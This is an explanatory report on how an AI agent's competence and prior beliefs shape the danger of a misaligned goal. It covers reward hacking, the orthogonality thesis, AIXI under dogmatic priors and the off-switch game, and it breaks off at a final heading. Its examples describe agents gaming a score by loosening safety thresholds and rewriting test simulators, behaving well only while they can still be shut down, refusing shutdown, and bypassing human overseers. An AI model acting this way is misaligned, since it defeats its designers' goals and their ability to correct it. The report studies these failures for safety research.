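# How an AI agent's competence and the quality of its priors affect the risk from misaligned goals

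## What competence, priors and misaligned goals mean

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that plays a video game or a language model that maintains a company's software. Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they give the agent a simpler goal, such as a high score or the approval of human raters. The alignment problem is how to build AI systems whose goals match what their designers want. If the goals don't match, the harm depends on the goal, how well the agent plans, and what it believes at the outset. Many writers on AI safety hold that skill and accurate beliefs make a wrong goal more dangerous, which is plausible for beliefs about how the world works but much less obvious for beliefs about what people want.

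### Goals and their stand-ins

The true objective is what the designers want, and the proxy is the imperfect stand-in that the agent optimises. A misaligned goal is one whose pursuit leads to outcomes the designers do not want. Even a small flaw in the proxy can produce one. OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's points as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a spot where it could circle endlessly, ramming another boat and a wall, and collect more points than it could by racing. *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) uses the boat as one of its two main cases. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. Goodhart's law is the more general observation that a measure stops tracking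 what people want once someone optimises it hard.

Bad results alone do not show that an agent's goal is misaligned. Dung imagines a crude chess program that loses to mediocre players. Its goal is to win, as its designer intended, but it is bad at chess.

### Competence

The chess program lacks competence, or optimising power, which is an agent's ability to find and carry out plans that score highly on its own goal, whatever that goal is. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) quotes Legg and Hutter's broader definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Competence doesn't require that range, since an agent can be very competent at running one power grid and useless at everything else.

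Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure competence. The method ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences, then finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The negative base-two logarithm of that fraction is the agent's optimising power in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good as that one, so the agent's optimising power is 2 bits. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good, the figure is about 20 bits. Because the ranking uses the agent's own preferences, the circling boat scores very highly.

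Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the figure for most real problems, and an early commenter objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely outcomes. The measure also reflects only the result, not the reason for it. An agent can miss a good outcome because its search is weak and it never thinks of the plan that leads there, or because its beliefs are false and it wrongly expects that plan to fail.

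### Three kinds of prior

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent or model holds before it sees new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the updated odds of a hypothesis are its prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

An agent's world prior is its starting beliefs about how the environment works and what each action will cause, and its preference prior is its starting beliefs about what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats these subjects as separate unknowns in its formal model of a designer and an agent. One is the environment, which determines the outcome of each course of action, and the other is the reward the designer would truly assign to each outcome. The very capable agent in this model knows the environment but has only a proxy for the reward.

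A behaviour prior is the distribution of actions or outcomes that optimisation starts from, or that a designer keeps the result close to. It need not be a belief about anything. For language models it is the base policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and developers often penalise the new model for straying from it. The distance is usually measured by KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution departs from another, in bits or nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). KL divergence is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. If the base policy takes an action one time in a thousand and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is the base-two logarithm of 1,000, or about 10 bits.

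"Prior" can also mean the goals that a training process tends to favour before any data come in. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses such tendencies more broadly as inductive biases, including a bias towards simple solutions. This report does not use "prior" in that sense, which concerns how an agent acquires its goal.

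### Strong priors and calibrated ones

A strong prior, whether right or wrong, puts most of its weight on a few possibilities, so it takes a lot of evidence to overturn. Beliefs are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things turn out true, so that outcomes given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) applied that test to football forecasts from seven language model versions and found no consistent bias in either direction. Accuracy requires more than calibration, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

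A skilled system can also be poorly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and estimate its chances of resolving them. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but its actual resolution rate was 10.3%. Resolving about one open research conjecture in ten takes great competence, yet the model overestimated its success rate sixfold. Its estimates were still informative. When a conjecture it resolved was compared with one it did not, it had rated the resolved one higher about 71% of the time. The runs were exploratory and had no fixed budget, so the size of the gap may differ under other conditions.

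### The case that capability makes misalignment worse

Dung claims that more capable systems can do more harm when misaligned and are also harder to align. The first claim is close to common sense, since a more powerful system gets further with whatever goal it has. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of it, in which catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence rather than incompetence.

Dung uses the boat example again to support his claim about difficulty. A less competent agent might never have found the high-scoring circle and would have raced as intended. He draws a test from this. If a system behaves worse because it is more capable, the fault lies in its goal. As systems improve, they find more of the gaps between the proxy and the true objective, and he expects a superintelligent system to find them all. Systems also become harder to oversee as they improve, because overseers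 will struggle to tell a system's discoveries from its fabrications if it reasons about science better than they do.

Dung's argument includes beliefs through situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge that it is a trained model, of how its designers trained it, and of what they intend and believe. A system with this knowledge and a wrong goal has a reason to behave well as long as people can still switch it off or retrain it. An accurate world prior, which includes facts about what people want, then helps the system pursue its wrong goal.

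Dung also concedes that capability can help. The ChatGPT of January 2023 produced falsehoods and slurs that its human raters would have marked down, partly because it generalised poorly from their feedback. A more capable model might generalise better. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes much further, arguing that as systems grow more capable and train on a broader range of situations, their goals can generalise wrongly in fewer ways and are less likely to do so. One toy agent learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they open, and any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. Dung's own evidence is thin, since he extrapolates from one game agent and one early chatbot. Measurements of how often successive frontier models cheat now provide more direct evidence on the dispute.

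### Knowing what people want and caring about it

An agent can explain why something is a mistake without being motivated to avoid it. The best-known statement of this gap is the orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent can use this skill to pursue any goal, so a brilliant agent could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

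David Hume held that beliefs alone never motivate anyone without some desire. That would answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is truly good and be moved by it. Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume's view. It is enough that an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override its beliefs about what is good, or that great intelligence need not produce those beliefs. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent.

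The thesis is about what is possible, and it doesn't estimate how likely a badly directed superintelligence is or how hard it would be to build a good one. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as mathematical ideals and as physically possible machines.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from goals as unrealistic. Decision theory assumes this separation by giving knowledge and utility separate variables. In living things, however, intelligence evolved to serve needs, and what an organism learns depends on what it must do to survive. This seems right about organisms, and it counts against treating every pairing of intelligence and goal as equally likely, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's claim about possible minds. The argument for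 risk needs only the weaker claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that success in training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goals, including human welfare.

A good preference prior is therefore not a safeguard by itself. An agent may accurately predict what its designers would object to and use that prediction only to hide it from them. The knowledge lowers the risk if the agent's goal makes it act on what people want.

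### An invented example: the outage log

Suppose a power company scores an agent on how few outages appear in the company's log. The company's true objective is a safe and steady supply. Many logged outages are protective shutdowns, which alarms trigger when equipment overheats. The agent could repair the equipment, which reliably scores 0.6, or loosen the alarm thresholds to stop the shutdowns. Loosening them scores 0.9 if it works and 0 if it fails, for example because a backup system restores the old settings. It also leaves overheating equipment running, which eventually causes a serious blackout that the score does not count.

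The agent's expected score from loosening the thresholds is 0.9 times its estimate of the chance that loosening works, so it prefers loosening when that estimate is above two thirds. The true chance is 0.95. An agent that puts the chance at 0.3 expects a score of 0.27 from loosening and repairs the equipment instead. An agent that correctly puts it at 0.95 expects 0.855 and loosens the thresholds. A weak searcher never thinks of loosening them. The goal is the same in every cell of the table, and the world prior is the only one of the three kinds of prior that varies.

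| | Poor world prior (0.3) | Accurate world prior (0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak search | Never thinks of loosening; repairs | Never thinks of loosening; repairs |
| Strong search | Expects 0.27 from loosening; repairs | Expects 0.855 from loosening; loosens the thresholds |

The harm occurs only when a misaligned agent has both strong search and accurate beliefs. In the other three combinations, an operator watching the agents sees the same diligent repairs that an agent with the right goal would make.

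Marklund and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a coding agent manages an energy grid and is rewarded based on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds, then rewrites the simulator so that its code keeps passing. The designers could patch the reward against that trick once they knew of it, but Marklund and colleagues worry that there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

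False beliefs can also make an agent overconfident. Suppose that on a second grid the backup system nearly always restores the thresholds, so loosening them works one time in ten. An over-optimistic agent that still believes the chance is 0.95 loosens them, usually fails, and averages 0.09. The repairs go undone, though the failed attempt may alert the operators to the agent's goal. The mathematicians' model, with its 0.617 against 0.103, was similarly overconfident about its own prospects. An accurate agent on the second grid expects only 0.09 from loosening, so it repairs the equipment, which scores better there. In this case a better world prior improves the agent's behaviour even though its goal is still wrong.

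Suppose the company instead gives the agent the correct goal and scores it on the supply customers actually receive over ten years. Repairing is still worth 0.6. Loosening is worth 0.9 if the alarms were needlessly sensitive and 0 if the equipment burns out, and the true chance that they were needlessly sensitive is 0.2. An agent that knows this expects 0.18 from loosening, so it repairs. An agent that believes the chance is 0.8 expects 0.72 from loosening, so it loosens the thresholds and probably causes the blackout, even though its goal is correct. An agent that always picks the plan with the highest expected score does at least as well on that score, on average, with accurate probabilities as with inaccurate ones. Accurate probabilities don't guarantee this for any other score, including the one its designers intended.

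### Good behaviour that rests on a deficiency

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "suboptimality alignment" for a system that has the wrong goal but behaves well in training because of some error or limitation in its reasoning or knowledge. The agents in the table that repair the equipment only because they search badly or believe something false are examples. The term does not cover an agent that has the right goal but makes mistakes.

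Their example is a cleaning robot that wants to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up ceases to exist, so it cleans, and its trainers are pleased. If it later learns that the dirt just goes somewhere else, it will no longer have a reason to clean. The robot is an example of the poor world prior in the outage table. An example of weak search is an agent that knows one simple strategy, which happens to suit its designers, but after running for long enough finds a complicated one that doesn't. Both are thought experiments, so they don't show how common such agents are.

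*(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment*, an essay by a self-described student, distinguishes an agent that doesn't know of a better strategy from one that knows of it but lacks the means to carry it out. In the essay's example, a traffic system learns to keep queues at red lights short. When the city later lets it control the road signs, it shortens the queues by sending drivers on long detours. The author concedes that the city would presumably keep measuring total travel time and correct the system. The distinction is still useful because operators decide which permissions to grant, while an agent may gain knowledge without supervision.

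A false belief holds an agent back for longer when the agent's prior is stronger. Suppose the outage agent that gives loosening the thresholds a 0.3 chance of working sees a test result that is 20 times more likely if loosening works than if it doesn't. Its estimate rises to about 0.9, well above the two-thirds it needs to act, so it loosens the thresholds. An agent that started at one in ten thousand would need four such independent results before it loosened them.

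## AIXI, an ideal reasoner that a bad prior makes incompetent

In the outage table, search and the world prior varied independently, so an agent could be good at one and bad at the other. One way to test how far that independence goes is to give bad beliefs to an agent that plans perfectly by definition. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined such an agent, AIXI, in 2000. It is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Its planning and goal are fixed, so the test varies only its world prior.

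### How AIXI works

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it starts by considering every environment that a computer program could simulate.

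AIXI weights these environments by simplicity. If the shortest program for an environment is K bits long, the environment gets a weight of 2^−K. An environment that takes 10 more bits to describe therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI's own prediction is the weighted average of the environments' predictions, called the mixture.

After each observation, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

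new weight = old weight × (probability the environment gave the observation ÷ probability the mixture gave it)

Environments that predicted the observation well gain weight, and the weight of those that ruled it out drops to zero. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, describes this as a generalisation of Karl Popper's view of science as conjecture and refutation.

AIXI then calculates each policy's expected reward under the updated mixture, discounting later rewards, and takes the next action specified by the best policy. A policy's value is this expected reward, scaled so that 1 means full reward at every step and 0 means no reward.

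The length of a program depends on the programming language, or formally on the universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction. A predictor that uses simplicity weights on a fixed sequence of bits makes at most K errors, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence, and changing the language alters K by no more than a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no similar guarantee limiting the effect of this choice.

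### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter start from any policy that a program can carry out, such as always pressing the left of two buttons. They then build a trap environment that gives the same predictions as the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, the trap gives zero reward forever, which they call hell. The dogmatic prior gives the trap a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, the trap gets about 99% of the weight and the mixture about 1%.

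At every step AIXI compares the two buttons. The trap and the ordinary mixture predict the same outcomes if it presses left, so the value of pressing left is the policy's expected reward under the mixture, say 0.3. If it presses right, it expects no reward under the trap and at most full reward under the mixture, so the overall value is at most about 0.01. AIXI presses left, and keeps doing so as long as the value of pressing left is above 0.01.

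Pressing left never produces evidence against the trap. The trap and the mixture give every observation the same probability while the agent follows the policy, so their weights are still 99% and 1% after a million steps. The outage agent gave up its false belief after one test result that was 20 times more likely if the belief was wrong, but here that ratio is always 1. Pressing right once would refute the trap if it earned any reward, but AIXI never presses right.

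A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform very poorly. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy in its prior gets only every third bit right. AIXI then averages a reward of one third per bit, while random guessing would average one half. If it faces a row of slot machines, it can get stuck on any machine that pays something.

A small change to the prior is enough to cause this. Leike and Hutter measure the change by how many extra bits the dogmatic machine needs to run the ordinary machine's programs, which is at most 10 if ε is 0.001. The same change would raise a predictor's maximum number of errors by about 10, but AIXI can lose nearly all the reward it could have earned.

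The result is stronger if AIXI has a finite lifetime. It can then meet only finitely many histories, and the chosen policy's expected reward under the ordinary mixture has a positive minimum across them. If ε is below that minimum, AIXI never departs from the policy. Every policy, however foolish, is therefore the one AIXI would follow under some prior. Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior, in which the environment scrambles the agent's actions with random bits. AIXI then expects the same reward whatever it does, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

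Some agents avoid this problem. An agent that cares only about the next reward predicts bits well under any of these priors, because it is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Leike and Hutter also make an exception for agents that look further and further ahead in environments where every mistake can be undone.

### Intelligence scores that depend on the prior

Legg and Hutter turned their broad definition of intelligence into a formula that averages the value a policy achieves across environments, giving simpler environments more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score if these weights match its prior.

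Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if its prior differs from the one used in the test. They also show that the same AIXI scores badly if the test gives most of its weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to full reward. Any policy that a program can carry out, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some prior. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

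Competence therefore depends on the world prior, even though planning can be separated from it. AIXI plans perfectly under every one of these priors, yet its results range from the best possible to nearly the worst. Yudkowsky's measure of optimising power would reflect this difference, because it is based on the outcome the agent achieves.

A milder version of the problem affects ordinary priors too, so it matters even if nobody would choose a dogmatic prior built on what Leike and Hutter themselves call an unnatural machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a result by Laurent Orseau, who called it the "good enough effect". In some environments, a Bayesian agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and that exploring further would lose more reward than it is likely to gain. If a better option opens up later, the agent never finds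 out. In Orseau's example, it then permanently falls short of the best achievable value by one half.

### What exploration repairs and what it costs

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, makes an agent explore more. The agent draws one environment at random, with each environment's probability equal to its current weight, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. If ε is 0.01, a dogmatic agent would draw an environment without the trap about once in a hundred times. Eventually one of these draws would lead it to press the right button, and the first reward it earned afterwards would show that there was no trap.

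Leike proved that in any environment, an agent using Thompson sampling does almost as well as possible on average in the long run. Intuitively, the agent eventually tests its mistakes. If it draws an environment that is too optimistic, it earns less reward than expected, and that environment loses weight. An environment that is too pessimistic loses weight when the agent draws a better one and earns rewards that were unlikely under the pessimistic one.

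All this testing can be wasteful. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.99, one of 1,000 others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent that discounts the future by 10% a step stays with the safe machine. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines to gain an extra 0.01 per step.

Testing can also destroy the agent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are guaranteed to approach the best achievable performance in every computable environment. They proved that, if the real environment offers no way to earn nearly full reward forever, such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Incapacitated means that it no longer has any chance even to destroy itself. The agent ends up this way because it has to keep trying everything to be sure of missing nothing, and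 that includes whatever destroys it. The performance guarantee still holds, because it is relative to the best the agent could do from its current situation, and every policy does equally badly in an inescapable trap.

Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor who picks actions for it, so it depends on having a mentor who knows which experiments to avoid. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring.

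Newer theory has not removed the problem of bad priors. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, as language models can. They warn that such an agent may be even more prone to dogmatic beliefs, because it can treat its own departure from a policy as evidence that it is in a low-reward world. They also prove that, whatever deterministic policies a group of agents follows, each agent could hold beliefs that make its own policy look best and that its experience never contradicts. They consider it an open problem how to explore both safely and thoroughly enough to overcome such beliefs.

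### Charging for the beliefs that explain behaviour

Dogmatic priors also cause trouble for anyone trying to tell from behaviour alone whether a system is pursuing a goal. An obvious test is whether the behaviour is optimal for some goal and some prior. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, points out that everything passes this test. One can always invent a reward for doing exactly what the system does, or a prior in which doing anything else ends in disaster. Her own definition of goal-directed intelligence makes such explanations pay for their complexity. In its simplest form, a policy's score for a given explanation is

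g = K(policy) − D(prior) − K(utility)

and the policy is credited with the explanation that gives it the highest g.

K(policy) is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the policy, judged by the proposed prior and utility function. It is small if a crude trick does as well. K(utility) is the length of the shortest program for the utility function. D(prior) is the KL divergence between the simplicity-weighted prior and the proposed one, which is large when the proposed prior gives far too little probability to hypotheses that are likely under the simplicity-weighted prior. The score is high if a simple utility function and a prior close to the simplicity-weighted one explain behaviour that no short program can match.

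A policy that plays a memorised list of 1,000 random actions needs a program of about 1,000 bits. A utility function that rewards only the actions on the list explains the policy perfectly, but it has to contain the list, so it also needs about 1,000 bits and g is close to zero. Kosoy says that putting the list in the prior instead fails for the same reason. For the agent that always presses left, g is also close to zero under any explanation, because a very short program can produce its behaviour.

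However, Kosoy's formula may not fully close the loophole for complicated policies. Its KL divergence is averaged over the simplicity prior, so a dogmatic prior that keeps a thousandth of its weight on the simplicity prior is at most 10 bits away, however long the list is. Leike and Hutter count the bits needed to describe the dogmatic machine to the ordinary one, which include the length of the policy, so a penalty of that kind would work better here.

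Kosoy also gives a version that takes computing time and memory into account. Chess has short rules and an easily recognised goal, but playing well takes either a lot of stored knowledge or a lot of calculation. Exhaustive search would play well and is a short program, so a measure that ignored time and memory would give a strong chess program a low score. Kosoy first thought the definition had to include time and memory to make sense, then found that it also works without them. Because the simplicity prior is uncomputable, an agent can be so good at acting on it that no program matches its results. In the version that ignores time and memory, changing the programming language alters the score by at most a constant, a protection that Legg and Hutter's measure lacks.

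One of Kosoy's readers objected that a simple wrapper can turn any deterministic policy into a reward function for following that policy, with almost no extra length, so every policy would still count as pursuing a goal. Kosoy replied that even this little extra length is far too much, because a goal must be much shorter than the policy to count. Another reader worried that the divergence would be infinite whenever the proposed prior ruled something out. Kosoy answered that she splits both priors into mixtures of possible environments and uses the smallest divergence that any such split gives.

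A third exchange concerned Kosoy's conjecture that highly intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs. A reader objected that two different goals can lead to the same behaviour, so nobody could be sure of identifying the real one. Kosoy replied that she aimed to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, which may not require identifying it. She also conceded that her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false.

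### Deliberately false beliefs as a safety measure

If a bad prior can make a perfect planner harmless, designers might try to install one on purpose, by choosing a safe policy and making a powerful agent believe that any departure from it ends all reward. The outage agent, for example, might believe that changing the alarm thresholds would leave its score at zero forever. Following the safe policy would never give it a reason to doubt this.

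The threat works only if it concerns something the agent cares about. AIXI's designers know its reward, but if training has given an agent a goal nobody intended, its designers may not know what would count as hell for it. They would also have trouble installing the belief. Meulemans and colleagues note that getting neural networks to reliably approximate Bayesian prediction from a simplicity prior is still an open problem, and designers would have to install a dogmatic prior just as precisely.

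Even if it worked, the designers would gain very little. Leike and Hutter prove that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI earn almost exactly the same reward as the chosen policy in every environment. Designers who already have a safe and useful policy could run it directly, without a dangerous planner behind it. If they have only examples of trusted behaviour, a Bayesian imitator can learn to predict it without any false beliefs. A pessimistic agent differs from both, because its caution comes from dangers that the evidence has not ruled out.

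The false belief is also easy to destroy by accident. Random exploration during training, a software fault or an operator overriding one action could make the agent depart from the policy. If it then earned any reward, the trap's weight would immediately fall to zero, leaving the agent with its original goal and much better beliefs from the ordinary mixture.

The threat also stops working when following the safe policy earns the agent almost no reward. Suppose the outage agent runs out of spare parts, so that repairs no longer improve its score. It loosens the thresholds once it expects to earn less from following the policy than from the small chance that the trap isn't real, and by then the equipment is already failing. The problem is worse when the safe policy includes switching off on command. If the agent earns nothing once it is off, obeying has a value of exactly zero. Refusing has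 a value slightly above zero as long as the ordinary mixture expects some reward from staying on, so the agent refuses for any positive ε, however small.

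## The off-switch game and an agent's beliefs about what people want

An agent that gets no reward once it is off has a reason to keep running. That can change if its goal is to get people what they want and it isn't sure what that is. When someone who knows what they want reaches for the switch, the agent learns that its plan is probably a bad one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot that wants whatever is best for the human. Because the robot's goal is correct by construction, the game isolates the effect of its prior beliefs about the human's preferences.

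### Act, switch off or wait

The robot is considering a single action, which would give the human a utility of U. Utility is a number for how much the human values an outcome, and a negative U means that the action does harm. The human knows U, but the robot has only beliefs about it. The robot has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which gives U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
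- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which gives U, or switches the robot off, which gives 0.

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting gives the larger of U and 0. A robot that doesn't wait can only go by its average expectation, E[U]. It acts if E[U] is positive and switches itself off otherwise. The difference is

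gain from waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is then at least as large as both E[U] and 0.

Suppose the robot thinks U, the action's value to the human, is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, while waiting has an expected value of 0.6 because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain from waiting is above zero whenever the robot thinks both a good and a bad outcome are possible. Even a robot 99% sure of a good outcome expects 0.98 from acting and 0.99 from waiting.

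The argument works because the human's choice depends on U and so gives the robot information about it. If only lightning could trip the switch, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], and the robot would have no reason to leave the switch enabled. A robot that is certain of U also gains nothing from waiting, so any doubt about the human's judgement can lead it to bypass the human.

### A human who makes mistakes

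Suppose a good action is worth +1 and a bad one −1, the robot is 99% sure that its action is good, and the human makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. Acting immediately is worth 0.98. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.99 × 0.95 − 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.94, so the robot bypasses the human. With these payoffs, a robot that favours the action will wait only if it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the human is.

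If the robot's 99% confidence is calibrated, bypassing the human is the right decision and gains 0.04 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. If such actions are actually good only 60% of the time, the robot is overconfident and should wait, because acting is worth 0.2 on average and waiting 0.55. But it still expects 0.98 from acting and 0.94 from waiting, so it acts. The two robots have the same goal, belief and reasoning, and differ only in how accurate the belief is.

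*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs about U and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case. Some of the printed formulas contain slips, but the comparison is simple. The robot prefers acting to waiting if the value it expects the human to lose by blocking good actions is greater than the harm it expects the human to prevent by blocking bad ones. In the example, these figures are about 0.05 and 0.01, so the robot acts. If the bad outcome were −50 instead of −1, the second figure would be about 0.48, and the robot would wait even though it is still 99% sure that the action is good.

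Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how widely the robot's beliefs about U were spread. A wider spread always gave the robot more reason to wait, but it produced the most value for the human when the spread matched what the evidence justified. A robot that is too unsure can't tell which actions are worth proposing. Excess uncertainty reduced value more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from, so the researchers expect deference to sacrifice more value as an AI's decisions become more complex.

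### The optimiser's curse

A robot that chooses among many actions can be overconfident about its choice even if its estimates are right on average, because it is more likely to choose an action whose value it has overestimated by chance. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option therefore tends to turn out worse than estimated.

If three options are all worth exactly 0 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the figure is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. On average, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by less if the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper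 puts the average shortfall at 0.54, replacing the 0.22 they first published. At three standard deviations apart, the shortfall is 0.07, and the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

Now suppose the true values also vary, following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as the errors do. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking of 100 options appears to be worth about 3.5. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from error, so on average half of that 3.5 is error, and the option is really worth about 1.8.

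| Options considered | Best-looking option appears to be worth | What it is worth on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

A more thorough search makes the robot more overconfident about its choice. With errors of this kind, the robot also finds better options, so the extra competence is still a net benefit.

Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior for how good the options are likely to be. In this example the prior and the estimate deserve equal weight, so the corrected value is half the estimate. The robot now expects 1.8, which is what it gets on average. However, halving every estimate doesn't change the ranking, so the robot still picks the same option.

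The correction can change which option is chosen if some estimates are noisier than others. An estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6 and becomes the higher of the two. The choice can also change when there is a safe alternative whose value is known. One reader of the essay imagined ten boxes of gold coins, one with an exact label of 50 and nine with very noisy labels, the highest of which was 60. Each of those nine boxes held 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 was the best choice.

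A robot with an off switch can safely wait for the human instead of acting. Suppose its best-looking action has an estimated value of 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1. If the robot takes this estimate at face value, it puts the chance that the action does harm at about one in 4,300. The corrected estimate is 1.75 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which puts the chance at about one in 150. The uncorrected robot underestimates the chance of harm by a factor of almost 30, so it will bypass some supervisors whom a calibrated robot would consult.

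The remedy needs a good prior, and another reader objected that it may just hide old mistakes in the prior. If there are many comparable options, the agent can estimate the prior from the options themselves. If 100 estimates have a variance of 2, and errors are known to account for 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. Statisticians call this a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who co-wrote a similar paper, notes that both papers use it. The analysis still requires knowing how large the errors are, which is hard for a robot that misunderstands people in ways it hasn't noticed.

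### When the human doesn't know everything

The human in the off-switch game knows exactly how good the action is. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has some code that works on just one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

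| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person blocks it on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0, and the overall average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the code for version 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has the code for version 2.0. The code for version 2.0 could crash the computer, while the code for version 1.0 at worst leaves the files where they are. Even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant has the right goal, their best strategy is for the assistant to bypass the person half the time.

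The cause here is what each side knows about the world, so a better prior over preferences would not remove it. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to wait, and that one facing a rational human who knows everything it knows can always wait. Between these extremes, telling the human more or the assistant less can make the assistant wait less often. *Human Control* (2023) derives sufficient conditions for such an agent to respect a shutdown request, including that the agent knows everything the human observes and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

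Better knowledge of the world can weaken an agent's reason to defer to people, even if its goal is correct. Deferring less is good for people as long as the agent is right about what they want, but it removes a check if the agent is wrong.

### Learning from orders with the wrong model

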